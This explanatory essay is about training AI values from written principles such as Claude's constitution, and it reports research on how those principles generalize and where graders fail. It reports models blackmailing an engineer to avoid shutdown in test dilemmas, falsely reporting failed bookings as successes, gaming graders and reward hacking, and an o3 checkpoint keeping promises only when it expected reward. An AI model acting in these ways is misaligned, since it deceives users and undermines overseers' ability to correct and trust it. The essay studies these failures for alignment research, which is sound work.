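Written principles let a developer explain a goal as well as reward it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's main statement of principles for its model Claude, describes the values and behaviour that the company intends Claude to have. It is about 20,000 words long, and Anthropic uses it in both supervised learning, where the model imitates examples, and reinforcement learning, according to the podcast page for *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026).

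*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to teach a model the constitution's principles. The model can learn from documents that discuss the constitution and from fictional stories about AIs that follow it. It can imitate conversations in which an assistant gives advice that fits the constitution. Reinforcement learning can also reward behaviour that agrees with the constitution.

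To produce the advice conversations, the researchers divided the constitution into sections and had Claude invent people with difficult problems related to each, such as a copyright dispute about AI-generated work. Claude improved each problem and drafted an answer. It then reread the conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit that section better.

A goal learned this way is harder to reduce to a single sensor. A language model's training text uses the word "clean" in many contexts, such as descriptions of kitchens, hospitals and rivers, and in almost none of them does it mean that someone has put a cloth over a camera. An agent that judged its plans by this concept would have no single reading to fake. Training on documents also gives the model nothing to tamper with, since the text it learns to predict is fixed in advance, like the labels that prevented collapse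 in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments.

Text can also clarify what ambiguous examples are meant to teach. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a written specification before training them on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents described. In the vault problem, the same correct answers fit both an honest AI and one that predicts what people will believe. A written explanation might make the AI more likely to learn to answer honestly, though it can't guarantee this.

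### Whether the principles carry over

Kutasov and colleagues tested their methods on fictional dilemmas in which a model works as an agent and can pursue its goal unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of cases across three such tests.

| Further training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 15% |
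| Similar dilemmas in which the model also explains its values | about 3% |
| The same method with about three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The advice conversations had the broadest effect. They contained only about 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million in the largest set of dilemmas like those in the test, and it was always the user rather than the AI who faced the dilemma. Training on them also improved results on a separate, wider audit, while training on the test-like dilemmas did not. The final rewrite against the constitution was crucial, since misbehaviour was 19% without it.

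In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about good AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although few if any of the stories involved blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. But 19% is still a high rate. The models had also learned about Claude's character without fully adopting it, since they still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe.

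Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, gave a less encouraging assessment in December 2026, about seven months later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect it only in narrow contexts. This partly agrees with the earlier results, since Kutasov and colleagues had also found that the most obvious training had narrow effects. But Anthropic had used their better methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so Lindsey's remark suggests that these methods did not solve the problem. His assessment is also a better guide to what a new attempt will achieve, because it covers many attempts rather than only the ones that worked best.

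OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about misaligned AIs made it behave worse in situations close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason through problems. On more realistic chat and agent tests, training on documents about well-behaved AIs rather than badly behaved ones made little difference.

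The two companies used different models and documents, so their results don't contradict each other. It may be especially important that Kutasov and colleagues' later reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, while OpenAI's later training aimed at reasoning. If this difference explains the results, principles last when later rewards support them and fade when the rewards are for something unrelated, as they are in most tasks that make a model more capable.

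### The grader that applies the words

However well a developer writes a principle, a person or another model has to apply it during reinforcement learning. The principle is worded at a high level, but the reward depends on that grader's verdict.

Graders can misapply a principle even when nobody is trying to fool them. Kutasov and colleagues tried choosing good examples for the dilemmas with the model that scored replies in Claude's ordinary training. It did worse than a simple check that the assistant had behaved well, probably because it was poor at recognising good behaviour in that setting.

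A model can also learn harmful behaviour that a grader misses. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini screen conversations and remove harmful ones before their model learned from them. In one version, the screening model followed a short, constitution-like list of principles. In others, it followed a general instruction, rated harm from 1 to 5, or supplied the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Screening often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking task, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead talked users out of their trips, for instance by raising doubts about the weather. In therapy-style chats, the model learned openly harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that had passed the screening.

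GPT-4o-mini was a small model, and a current grader would catch more. But the model being trained would also be more capable, so a better grader helps only if it improves faster than the model's ability to get around it.

One reply is that the verdict need not become the model's goal. A child may learn honesty partly from a parent's praise and still be honest when the parent is away. Similarly, a model that already has a rich concept of honesty could learn to value honesty itself, and the grader's verdicts would only strengthen that value. This is plausible when the verdicts are nearly always right, but when they are predictably wrong, training favours a model that aims for a favourable verdict, as in the vault problem. The late checkpoint of o3, which kept promises or not depending on what it believed the grader rewarded, shows that a model can understand what honesty requires and still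 treat it as a means to a good grade.

Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack rewards in tasks where hacking earns reward. They conclude that developers also have to make the rewards consistent with the constitution. This means repairing graders one by one, which general principles had seemed to make unnecessary.

### Reward functions in code

Steven Byrnes doubts that developers will remain able to set an AI's goals in ordinary language. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that language models behave in broadly human ways because they learn mainly by imitating human text. He illustrates this with rough, partly invented figures for the chance that a model produces a correct proof of a hard theorem: 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after learning to predict text, and 30% after reinforcement learning. By these figures, imitation multiplies the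 chance by 10⁴⁷ and reinforcement learning by only 300. Models pick up human habits and values along with the abilities they imitate, so a developer can ask a model in ordinary language to be honest and get something close to honesty.

Byrnes expects a future kind of AI that learns from its own experience, as he thinks brains do, rather than by copying text. Such an AI could read every book about honesty and learn only facts about what people call honest. Its goals would come from its reward function. Programmers would write that function in a language such as Python, and training would follow the code even where it differed from what they meant. Silver and Sutton's agents, whose reward combines measurements in a way guided by user feedback, would be a step toward this kind of AI.

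A few lines of Python can turn a goal stated in ordinary language into a reward by sending an agent's behaviour to a language model, asking whether it was honest, and using the reply as the reward. Byrnes doesn't think a similar proposal, a classifier trained on examples of good and bad behaviour, would work. He argues that in today's language models, training on human ratings only slightly adjusts behaviour learned by imitation, and developers usually penalise the model for moving far from where it started. An agent that learned everything from reward would need much stronger training, and would learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes. It would also have no reason to prefer "don't do bad things" to "don't get caught doing bad things", since both earn the same reward until the agent can act undetected.

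Byrnes also considers the objection that strong training against such a classifier makes a language model print harmless nonsense, such as the word "bean" over and over. He answers that a more powerful learner would exploit the classifier's mistakes competently. The coding models of 2026 have since fooled their graders with working programs, which supports his answer.

The same models are also the best evidence against Byrnes's larger argument. They have had far more reinforcement learning than earlier models, yet Kutasov and colleagues' results show that principles learned from text still affect what they do. If the most capable systems continue to start from human text, developers won't have to specify honesty in Python code. Byrnes's prediction of a new kind of AI may be wrong, or such an AI may arrive only after language models have helped to design its reward function.

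This reply weakens if reinforcement learning comes to dominate the training of language models, and Byrnes says people should then worry more about those models too. He hopes for a reward function in readable code that responds to what an agent is thinking as well as what it does. He believes human genes build compassion into the brain with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of such code, but nobody yet knows what those lines would be.
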